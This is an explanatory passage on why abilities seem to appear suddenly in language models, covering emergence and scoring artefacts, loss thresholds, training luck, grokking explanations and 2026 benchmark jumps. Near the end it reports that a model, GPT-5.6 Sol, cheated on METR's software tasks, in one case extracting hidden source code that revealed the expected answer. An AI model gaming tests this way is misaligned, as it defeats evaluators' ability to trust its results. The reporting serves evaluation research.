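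Researchers can test Byrnes's added conditions separately, by building systems that differ in whether they can judge their own ideas and permanently keep the good ones. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, already did both in a narrow field, where the rules determine who has won. If systems that could do both in many fields improved no faster than systems that could not, Byrnes would probably have picked the wrong conditions. If they improved much faster, Pope could still be right that human evolution was poor evidence that they would, but he would be wrong that AI had no comparable bottleneck left to remove.

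## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models

The rise of humans happened only once, so nobody can rerun it with one of its supposed causes removed. Language models are easier to experiment on, because researchers can train many of them, change one thing at a time and score the same answers in several ways. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

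In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and said nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, developers may get no warning. But if the abilities only seem sudden because of how they are scored, a different score might provide that warning.

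### The curves of 2022

One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than random guessing, while the largest models, with 70 to 280 billion, scored well above chance.

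In another test, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, so the old design had not made the task impossible.

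Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, but LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

These curves stay flat and then rise. They would look much the same whether larger models had acquired something new, the scoring hid gradual progress, the ability needed a certain amount of general training, or the ability arose by luck in each training run. Because each explanation makes such a curve about equally probable, the likelihood ratios between them are close to 1, as they were for rain and the cart. To choose between the explanations, researchers had to vary something other than model size.

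### Scores that hide gradual progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score produced the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

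| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of right tokens | Expected points in 100 questions | Expected points in 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 8 | 11 | 1,074 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 60 | 5,987 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, a step half as large, adds 49. A model at 0.5 has a 91 per cent chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability altogether. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would probably get about ten right. Partial credit would reveal the progress even on a short test, because the average number of correct tokens per answer rises from 5 to 8 to 9.5.

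Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to size through the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one. The average loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. If a model has N parameters and its loss per token is (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative, then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

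and the chance of getting an answer of L tokens right is about p^L. For example, suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, starting from a model at p = 0.5. The chance of getting all ten tokens right then goes from 0.001 to 0.03, 0.18 and 0.42. Nothing abrupt has happened to the model at any point. (The paper admits that errors on different tokens are not really independent, so this is only an approximation.)

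The explanation predicts that partial credit and larger tests will show the smaller models improving gradually. If those models had no ability, extra questions would only have produced more wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models that ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved gradually with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Both results meet Peirce's condition, since models without the ability would probably have produced different results.

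They had also predicted that accuracy would fall roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and it did. This is weaker evidence about the jumps, because it compares long and short answers from the same model. A model could have acquired its skill with single digits suddenly and still do worse on longer answers. Four models are also few for judging smoothness, especially since the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

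Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. The model gets a point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If the most probable wrong option has a probability of 0.30, raising the right one from 0.10 to 0.29 doesn't change the score, but raising it to 0.31 adds a full point. The average score will jump if the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a total score can seem to have a threshold because it combines easy and hard questions, even if each group improves more smoothly.

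Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the claimed abilities in BIG-Bench. More than 92 per cent of them appeared under just two of its 39 preferred scores, exact match and multiple choice. This fits the explanation, but the strength of the support depends on how often BIG-Bench used those two scores. If 92 per cent of all the results had come from them, the figure would be no evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scored the same task in several ways, and the jumps did not show up under the other scores.

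They also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. In networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen limit, the score jumped. This shows that the scoring method alone can create a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

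Another danger is searching until something turns up, as with the legend and its 20 resemblances. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and with about 40 scores and 10 families of models, that makes some 88,000 combinations. (The paper's figure is about a million.) If one in a thousand of the 88,000 looked like a jump by chance, there would be 88 such jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the earlier reports of emergent abilities in language models were probably mirages, but not that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

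### Was the hidden progress real?

Wei and colleagues had already considered the role of scoring. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks that LaMDA seemed to acquire suddenly fell as models grew, even among models that still scored close to chance. This favours the artefact explanation over the idea that small models were learning nothing relevant.

But on the three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave higher probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. The average probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at about the size where accuracy rose. Similarly, a student can learn that the answer to a history question is usually a name without learning which name is correct.

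Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with written answers, using measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. This counts against the artefact explanation, but some partial-credit measures also change sharply in response to small changes in error. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in a simulation that one of them, ROUGE-L-Sum, falls steeply when the error per token rises only slightly.

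A similar problem affects one of the tests that favoured the artefact explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of the options, and the jumps disappeared. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object that this score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Lower scores are better. With four options, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, even though neither model's probabilities depend on the question. Du and colleagues think that only the largest LaMDA model scored better than it would have by giving every option equal probability, but this depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and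 colleagues scaled the scores.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under an all-or-nothing score but gradual under a finer one. The sudden rise in fully correct answers matters in practice, because a sum with only most of its digits right is of little use to someone who needs the correct total. But someone tracking accuracy on individual digits might have predicted the rise, and under the 2022 definition, an ability is emergent only if it could not have been predicted in this way.

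### A threshold in training loss

Du and colleagues proposed that an ability appears when a model's average loss on its training text falls below a certain level. Larger models usually reach a given loss sooner, so a threshold in loss would look like a threshold in size if researchers trained every model on the same amount of text. The paper writes the loss of a model with N parameters as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

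where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove. Suppose that L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.3 and N₀ is one billion. A model with a billion parameters then has a loss of 2.7. If an ability needs a loss of 2.2, it will appear at about ten billion parameters, because halving the removable part of the loss takes about ten times as many.

This explanation predicts that a small model will gain the ability if it trains long enough to reach the threshold, and that a large one will lack it if training stops too early. An explanation based on size alone predicts neither. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, and tested copies of each saved at different stages of training. On 12 tests in English and Chinese, the results for all three sizes fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most of the tests they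 did not when plotted against the computing power used in training.

On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

Scoring MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures did not remove the threshold. Du and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can record small improvements. It stayed flat while the loss was above about 2.2 and rose once the loss fell below that. The Brier score improved earlier, but it did not beat the 0.75 that comes from giving every option equal probability until the models had passed the threshold. The artefact explanation predicted gradual progress, so these results count against it for these two exams.

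The results on the mathematics problems do not count against the hypothesis that scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden, because Du and colleagues scored only exact answers. Small models may have been getting better at individual steps without ever reaching the right result, just as a model can get better at individual tokens without getting a whole answer right. Even on the examinations, scores began to improve at the threshold and then rose gradually, rather than jumping to mastery.

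*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found something similar in networks that had to recall and continue earlier sequences. Larger networks needed fewer training examples to acquire one such ability, but all acquired it at a loss of about 0.065. In another setting, the smallest network was an exception and acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

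The figure of 2.2 applies only to models that share a training text and a way of dividing it into tokens, since both affect the loss. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers changed the training text and found that a lower loss did not always bring better performance. We can use a loss threshold to predict when an ability will appear, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model or why MMLU scores start to rise at 2.2 rather than 2.5.

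### A minimum size, or a better use of the prompt

Some tasks may be impossible for a network below a certain size. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem whose steps each depend on the one before might need at least about as many layers as steps, because a network processes its input one layer at a time. This explanation predicts that no amount of training will help a network that is too small. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that fits this prediction. The paper calls it a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim, but it refutes only the claim that all jumps are mirages, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not made. The task also does not show that GPT-3's jump in arithmetic ability had the same cause.

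*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another possible explanation. Wei and colleagues usually gave the models a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. Larger models are better at using such examples, and instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions, improves how well they follow a prompt. If that is the whole explanation, much of the larger models' advantage should disappear when researchers leave out the examples and the extra training. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several checks before claiming an emergent ability, including removing the examples.

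### Luck in the training run

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. But every run starts from random parameter values and goes through its data in a random order, so a second run at the same size can give a different result.

Suppose that models of four increasing sizes have a 10, 40, 80 and 100 per cent chance of acquiring an ability. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, there is an 83 per cent chance that its results will show a single jump from failure to success, even though the chances rise gradually. The jump will fall between the second and third sizes 43 per cent of the time, one size earlier 29 per cent of the time and one size later 11 per cent of the time. The laboratory can discover that the jump's position varies only by repeating the training.

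Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then giving them 40-digit numbers. They trained networks of each size from 200 random starts. At many sizes the results had two peaks, one for runs that did well and one for runs that nearly always failed. With the same data and settings, performance changed smoothly with network size for some starts and suddenly for others. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

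There was also a real minimum size. Single-layer networks failed on the longer numbers however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But success became the most common result only in larger networks, so someone who trained one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

Two peaks could also be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, since a small difference in accuracy per digit makes a large difference in how often a 40-digit answer is entirely correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained. This measure is continuous, but one bad token is still enough to give an answer a poor score.

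Their MMLU experiment is a better answer to the objection. They took language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the parameters of the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of MMLU questions and news. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. Most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero when MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, because the models did not answer in the required form. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, which is the score expected from guessing. When MMLU questions made up more than 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored roughly at the level of guessing or better, as the larger model already did at 10 per cent.

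The ordinary loss on the answers also had two peaks at the 10 per cent mixture, and a statistical test found that a distribution with a single peak would produce such a result with a probability below 0.001. So the split was not an artefact of the scoring. However, the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. That is a much smaller achievement than knowing law or medicine, though it could still cause a jump in the score.

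These results also make it unlikely that the loss threshold is the whole explanation. Across the 80 runs, the distribution of average training loss had one smooth peak, while the distribution of MMLU scores had two. In Du and colleagues' account, ability begins at a certain loss and grows gradually from there. A smooth spread of losses should then produce a cluster of scores at chance and a tail of higher scores, but no second peak. Du and colleagues could hardly have seen a second peak, because they compared models of different sizes rather than many runs of the same model.

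In a third experiment, networks learned to turn sentences into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Networks with three layers scored about 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Of the 80 runs with six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. Each of those networks had learned one of the rules, and the larger size made the correct rule more likely but did not guarantee it.

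### Sparse attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when such an ability appears. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models had 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size.

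One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run. If researchers train every model for the same number of steps, the larger ones will therefore have the ability more often, which could produce a jump between sizes.

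Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as successful when its most probable next token was the right one. This score is all-or-nothing, but they also plotted the probability of the right token, which is continuous. That probability stayed very low and then rose steeply between two saved copies of the model. Since the answer was a single token, errors on several tokens could not have combined to create the jump. Plotting the logarithm of the probability might still reveal earlier progress, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would be invisible on an ordinary graph.

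The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. These models contain many attention heads, which take information from earlier tokens. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it takes from each one. Just before the ability appeared, the important heads spread their attention fairly evenly. Just after, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to copy.

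Baherwani and colleagues took the attention pattern of one head in the later copy of the model and forced the same head in the earlier copy to use it. They did this for every head and selected the 16 with the largest effect. Supplying several of these patterns together gave the earlier copy most of the performance it lacked. This result may somewhat exaggerate the heads' importance, because the researchers chose them for that effect. But if the patterns had merely accompanied the new ability, supplying them should not have produced it early. The researchers found similar results for completing patterns and for working out which person in a sentence receives something.

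They also trained small networks on an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 earlier values. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped sharply each time a network learned which values one of the outputs depended on. When the researchers pushed a network's attention towards the right values, it learned smoothly and almost at once. Loss is already a logarithmic measure, so the sceptic's question about Pythia doesn't apply here.

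Sudden learning of this kind is compatible with the smooth fall in average loss that Schaeffer and colleagues started from. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average loss will still fall smoothly. A smooth average therefore gives little reason to expect smooth progress on any particular task. Grokking, in which a network abruptly switches late in training from memorising its training examples to solving new ones, is a different case because the training loss has already settled by then.

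The Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens with harder abilities in larger models, such as arithmetic in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Different explanations for different tasks

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The dispute persists partly because people argue about emergent abilities in general, while the experiments test models on particular tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that some jumps are mirages and others are not, depending on the task and on how the model learns.

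Jumps in ability can have different causes, and these can combine. The scoring method explains much of GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic, and attention patterns explain why the small Pythia models began to copy sequences. If a model suddenly gets better at predicting individual digits, an all-or-nothing score will make its improvement on long sums look even more sudden. On MMLU, a model has to learn both to recognise the right answer and to give it in the required form, and it may learn one suddenly and the other gradually.

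| Explanation | Distinguishing prediction | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| The score hides gradual progress | Partial credit and larger tests show small models improving steadily | True of GPT-3's arithmetic in Schaeffer and colleagues; false of MMLU and C-Eval in Du and colleagues, who measured the probability of the right option |
| The ability needs a certain training loss | Models of different sizes gain it at the same loss | True of three model sizes on four tests in Du and colleagues; hard to square with the two-peaked MMLU results in Zhao and colleagues |
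| The ability needs a minimum size | No amount of training or luck helps a smaller network | True of an artificial retrieval task and of adding longer numbers; not established for the abilities reported in 2022 |
| Larger models use examples and instructions better | The advantage shrinks without examples in the prompt or training in following instructions | A recommended check, but none of the experiments above isolated it |
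| Training runs differ by luck | Repeating the training moves the jump, and the results form two groups | True of addition, question formation and the MMLU answer format in Zhao and colleagues, including under continuous measures |
| The model must find the right attention patterns | Supplying the patterns brings out the ability early | True of simple tasks in Baherwani and colleagues, in models with up to 410 million parameters |

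## Sudden generalisation in small networks

A network can also gain an ability suddenly while its size stays the same. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples switches late in training to solving new ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in networks small enough that anyone can repeat the experiment with a single graphics processor.

### Arithmetic on a clock

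Most studies use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The full table has 12,769 sums (113 × 113). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30 per cent of the sums and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input shows that 60 comes after 59.

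Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, while test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The delay can be much longer. Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table modulo 97. It fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as the ratio of these two times, which here is about 1,000.

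The delay grows as the training set shrinks, and disappears when there is enough data. On another task, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point removed raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 to 25 per cent would therefore make that time five to eight times as long.

Small networks allow cleaner tests than large language models because researchers can train them many times, changing one factor and keeping everything else fixed. Researchers also know the correct rule and can check every sum the network has not seen. For example, an earlier comparison had changed several properties at once, so the experiment in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) used 960 runs to cover all 16 combinations of four design choices.

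### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their finished network adds. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. On one circle, the score of a possible answer c to the sum a + b is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the number of times the numbers wind round the circle. The score is highest for the right answer, but with a single value of k the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1. The network uses five values of k and adds the scores, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that nearly ties on one circle usually falls well behind on another.

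Knowing this, the researchers could look for the mechanism in earlier copies of the network. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the circles. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the mechanism grew gradually, although performance on new sums barely changed. The jump came after that, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. Weight decay is a common training technique that shrinks every parameter, or weight, slightly at each step.

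This gradual growth counts against one rival explanation, that training moves at random among settings that fit the training examples until it finds one that also fits the other examples. If training worked this way, there would be no reason to expect steady progress before the jump. But the other explanations of grokking all allow for such progress, so Nanda and colleagues' result does not help to choose between them.

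Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive measures like theirs from the finished network and then apply them to earlier copies.

### Returning to memorisation

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why the rule eventually replaces the memorised answers. Both solutions get the training examples right. Training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident, which means raising the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore minimises

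prediction loss + (λ/2) × (weight norm)²

where the weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. In the long run, this favours whichever solution produces the same logits from smaller weights. On this account, the network memorises first because memorising is quicker to learn, and the rule takes over because it is more efficient.

Each extra example takes more weight to memorise, but the rule takes the same weight however many examples there are. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore take less weight than the rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they kept training it on too small a part of the same table. They expected a sharp threshold that did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because that strength does not affect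 which solution is more efficient.

The experiments confirmed both predictions. Test accuracy stayed high when the remaining training set was large enough and fell nearly to zero when it was too small, a drop the researchers called "ungrokking". The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

Varma and colleagues caused ungrokking by removing examples without adding new ones, whereas ordinary forgetting often happens when a network trains on something new. Ordinary forgetting might still be proposed as an explanation. It is compatible with a sharp threshold that stays the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, but it gives no particular reason to expect one.

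A successful prediction is weaker evidence against a rival that predicts nothing than against one that predicts a different result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the efficiency account gives this pattern a probability of 0.9. If a rival gives it 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 18. If the rival makes no prediction, its likelihood is the probability we would have given the pattern without either explanation. Someone who knew how easily networks forget might put that at 0.3, which would make the ratio 3.

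Another of their predictions is weaker because the efficiency account barely constrained the outcome. Near the critical training set size, it allowed the network to end up with either one solution or a mixture of both and middling test accuracy. In 200 runs slightly above that size, at least six ended with middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory did not strictly imply this result, and they suspect that many of those runs would have grokked fully with more training.

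### Grokking while the weights grow

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked grokking to the size of the weights. In their account, a network with large weights can fit its training examples, but it generalises only when the weight norm is in a middle range. If the weights start too large, the network memorises quickly and generalises later, once weight decay has shrunk the weights.

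Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a small network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm rose. If grokking required the weights to shrink, the network would not have grokked, so in this case the rival hypothesis did predict a different result.

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that grokking requires shrinking weights, but shrinking weights may still cause grokking where there is weight decay. Varma and colleagues had already accepted that grokking can occur without weight decay. They speculated that some other tendency in training also favours efficient solutions, adding to the effect of weight decay. That would save their account, but they did not measure this tendency.

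Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to the network starting out "lazy", meaning that it first fits the training examples using its initial features and only later learns features that suit the task. They controlled how lazy the network was by multiplying its output by a number α. If α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the examples, so the features hardly change. Reducing α should make the network learn features sooner and shorten the delay.

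The delay shrank, including in a network like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, where it almost vanished at an α of 0.15. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in the same way without changing the initial weight norm, so an explanation based only on that norm predicts no change. The efficiency account fits the result because it requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than the memorised answers but does not explain why.

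Slow feature learning cannot explain every case either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed.

### A rounding error

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any technique that discourages a network from overfitting its training examples). They took this as evidence that weight decay drives the network towards the rule. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports another reason for the failure to grok.

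Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up all its logits by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answers. Without weight decay, training therefore keeps increasing them. Computers usually store these values with about seven significant digits, so a probability of 0.99999999 is rounded to exactly 1. The loss on that example is then zero, and the right answer no longer provides any signal for learning.

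If rounding stops the network from learning, preventing the rounding should allow grokking without regularisation. When Prieto and colleagues used more digits, test performance rose further before learning stopped. When they replaced the formula that turns logits into probabilities with a gentler one, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked without any regularisation, again while their weights grew. They also changed the training method so that it could not simply scale up the weights. This removed the delay, and one network reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps.

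The explanations from 2023 did not cover how many digits the computer keeps, so these results do not refute any of them. But the results do weaken some of the evidence that weight decay matters. Rounding would have stopped the unregularised networks whether or not weight decay favours efficient solutions, so their failure to generalise does little to support that idea.

### Large weights or large logits

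Experiments from 2026 have separated factors that earlier work had changed together. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that networks of the same kind grokked at almost the same weight norm, even with different amounts of training data. The weights may have to shrink to that norm before the network can grok, or they may just happen to have reached it by then. To test this, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. If the weights had to shrink to a particular norm, a network held above it would never grok. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but took longer at higher norms.

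Rescaling the weights also changes the logits, so either could have caused the longer delay. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two effects by dividing the logits by a fixed number before calculating the loss. For addition modulo 59, holding the weight norm 15 per cent above its usual value raised the time to grok from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Returning the logits to their usual size while keeping the weights large removed 83 per cent of the extra time.

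Dividing the logits is almost the same as reducing Kumar and colleagues' α, so this result fits their explanation as well as one based on overconfidence. The two explanations' predictions differ under squared error, because large logits cannot keep lowering that loss. Kumar and colleagues could still control the delay with α under squared error, which favours slow feature learning in that setting. Truong's figures come from small networks on modular addition, and he led both preprints, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the experiments.

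Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested feature learning more directly. He added a term to the training loss that encouraged the network to form similar representations of pairs of numbers with the same sum, pairs with the same difference, or pairs grouped at random. Only grouping by sum made grokking happen sooner. Grokking still occurred with grouping by difference, but random grouping prevented it. If any extra pressure on the network's features were enough to speed up grokking, all three groupings should have done so.

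| Result | Explanation that predicted otherwise | Explanations that were silent or compatible |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism grows before the jump | Random wandering | Efficiency; slow feature learning |
| Training on too little data brings back memorisation | None | Ordinary forgetting; slow feature learning |
| Networks grok while their weights grow | Shrinking weights are necessary | Efficiency, if something besides weight decay favours it |
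| Preventing rounding allows grokking without regularisation | Regularisation is necessary | Slow feature learning |
| Networks grok at a range of fixed weight norms | One particular norm is necessary | Slow feature learning |
| Only the right grouping speeds up grokking | Any extra pressure on features helps | Efficiency; weight norm |

### Different questions about the same jump

Several of these explanations are not rivals, because they explain different contrasts. Efficiency explains why the network eventually follows the rule rather than continuing to memorise. Slow feature learning explains why it does so late rather than at once. Rounding explains why some networks never follow the rule, rather than just taking longer.

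*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines ideas from the efficiency and slow feature learning accounts. Training first moves quickly to a lazy solution that fits the examples, then slowly towards one with better features. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this second stage. If both accounts are right, ungrokking can be evidence for the efficiency account without being evidence against slow feature learning.

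It is less clear how far any of this applies to large language models. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp change assumes only two groups of solutions, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient. They expect a language model to combine many mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

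## Sudden rises in the scores of the strongest AI systems

Researchers can retrain a small network hundreds of times to find out why it groks, but training one of the strongest AI systems costs too much for outsiders, and developers rarely share the details. Outsiders mostly have to work from test scores, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one version of the test and 99.9 per cent on another.

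### The same model in two harnesses

The two versions differed in the harness, the software around a model during a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

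What the change of harness explains depends on which scores are compared. It explains why Astra scored 99.9 per cent rather than 62.7, since the model was the same both times. It does not explain why Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Opus 5 only 30.16, because the standard harness is the same for every company's models. Of the rise of about 70 points from 30.16 to 99.9, the change of harness accounts for about 37.

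That mistake was common in September. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had taken the test in the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself.

The size of the harness effect also depends on how much reasoning Astra did. Its users can choose between six levels of reasoning effort:

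| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores in the standard harness but barely affects them in the adapter. At low effort in the standard harness, Astra did worse than Opus 5 did in July, so even the like-for-like comparison depends on the effort setting.

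If the adapter alone could produce a nearly perfect score, an older OpenAI model using it should also score close to 100 per cent. If the older model gained much less, the high score would depend on both the adapter and something new in Astra.

Another rival explanation is that Astra succeeded by trying many moves. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even when they solved a game. But in the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind trial and error would very probably have taken more moves.

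### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

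| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

All three results come from the same model and the same attempts, so the scoring rule accounts for the whole difference between them, a factor of at least 24. Whether Sol was ahead of its competitors also depends on the rule. The Decoder notes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had earlier reached at least 16 hours, which is more than Sol's lowest figure and far less than its highest. It adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so figures in this range are not very reliable.

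If one model scored higher than another only because the scoring rule changed, scoring both by the same rule would remove the difference. But that rule could still be wrong. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. To find out, METR would have to fix the tasks so that the cheating no longer worked, and run them again.

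METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from Sol's other scores and the long-term trend in AI that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This is a reasonable use of a prior, but it means Sol's time horizon cannot also be evidence that the trend has continued.

### Problems seen in training

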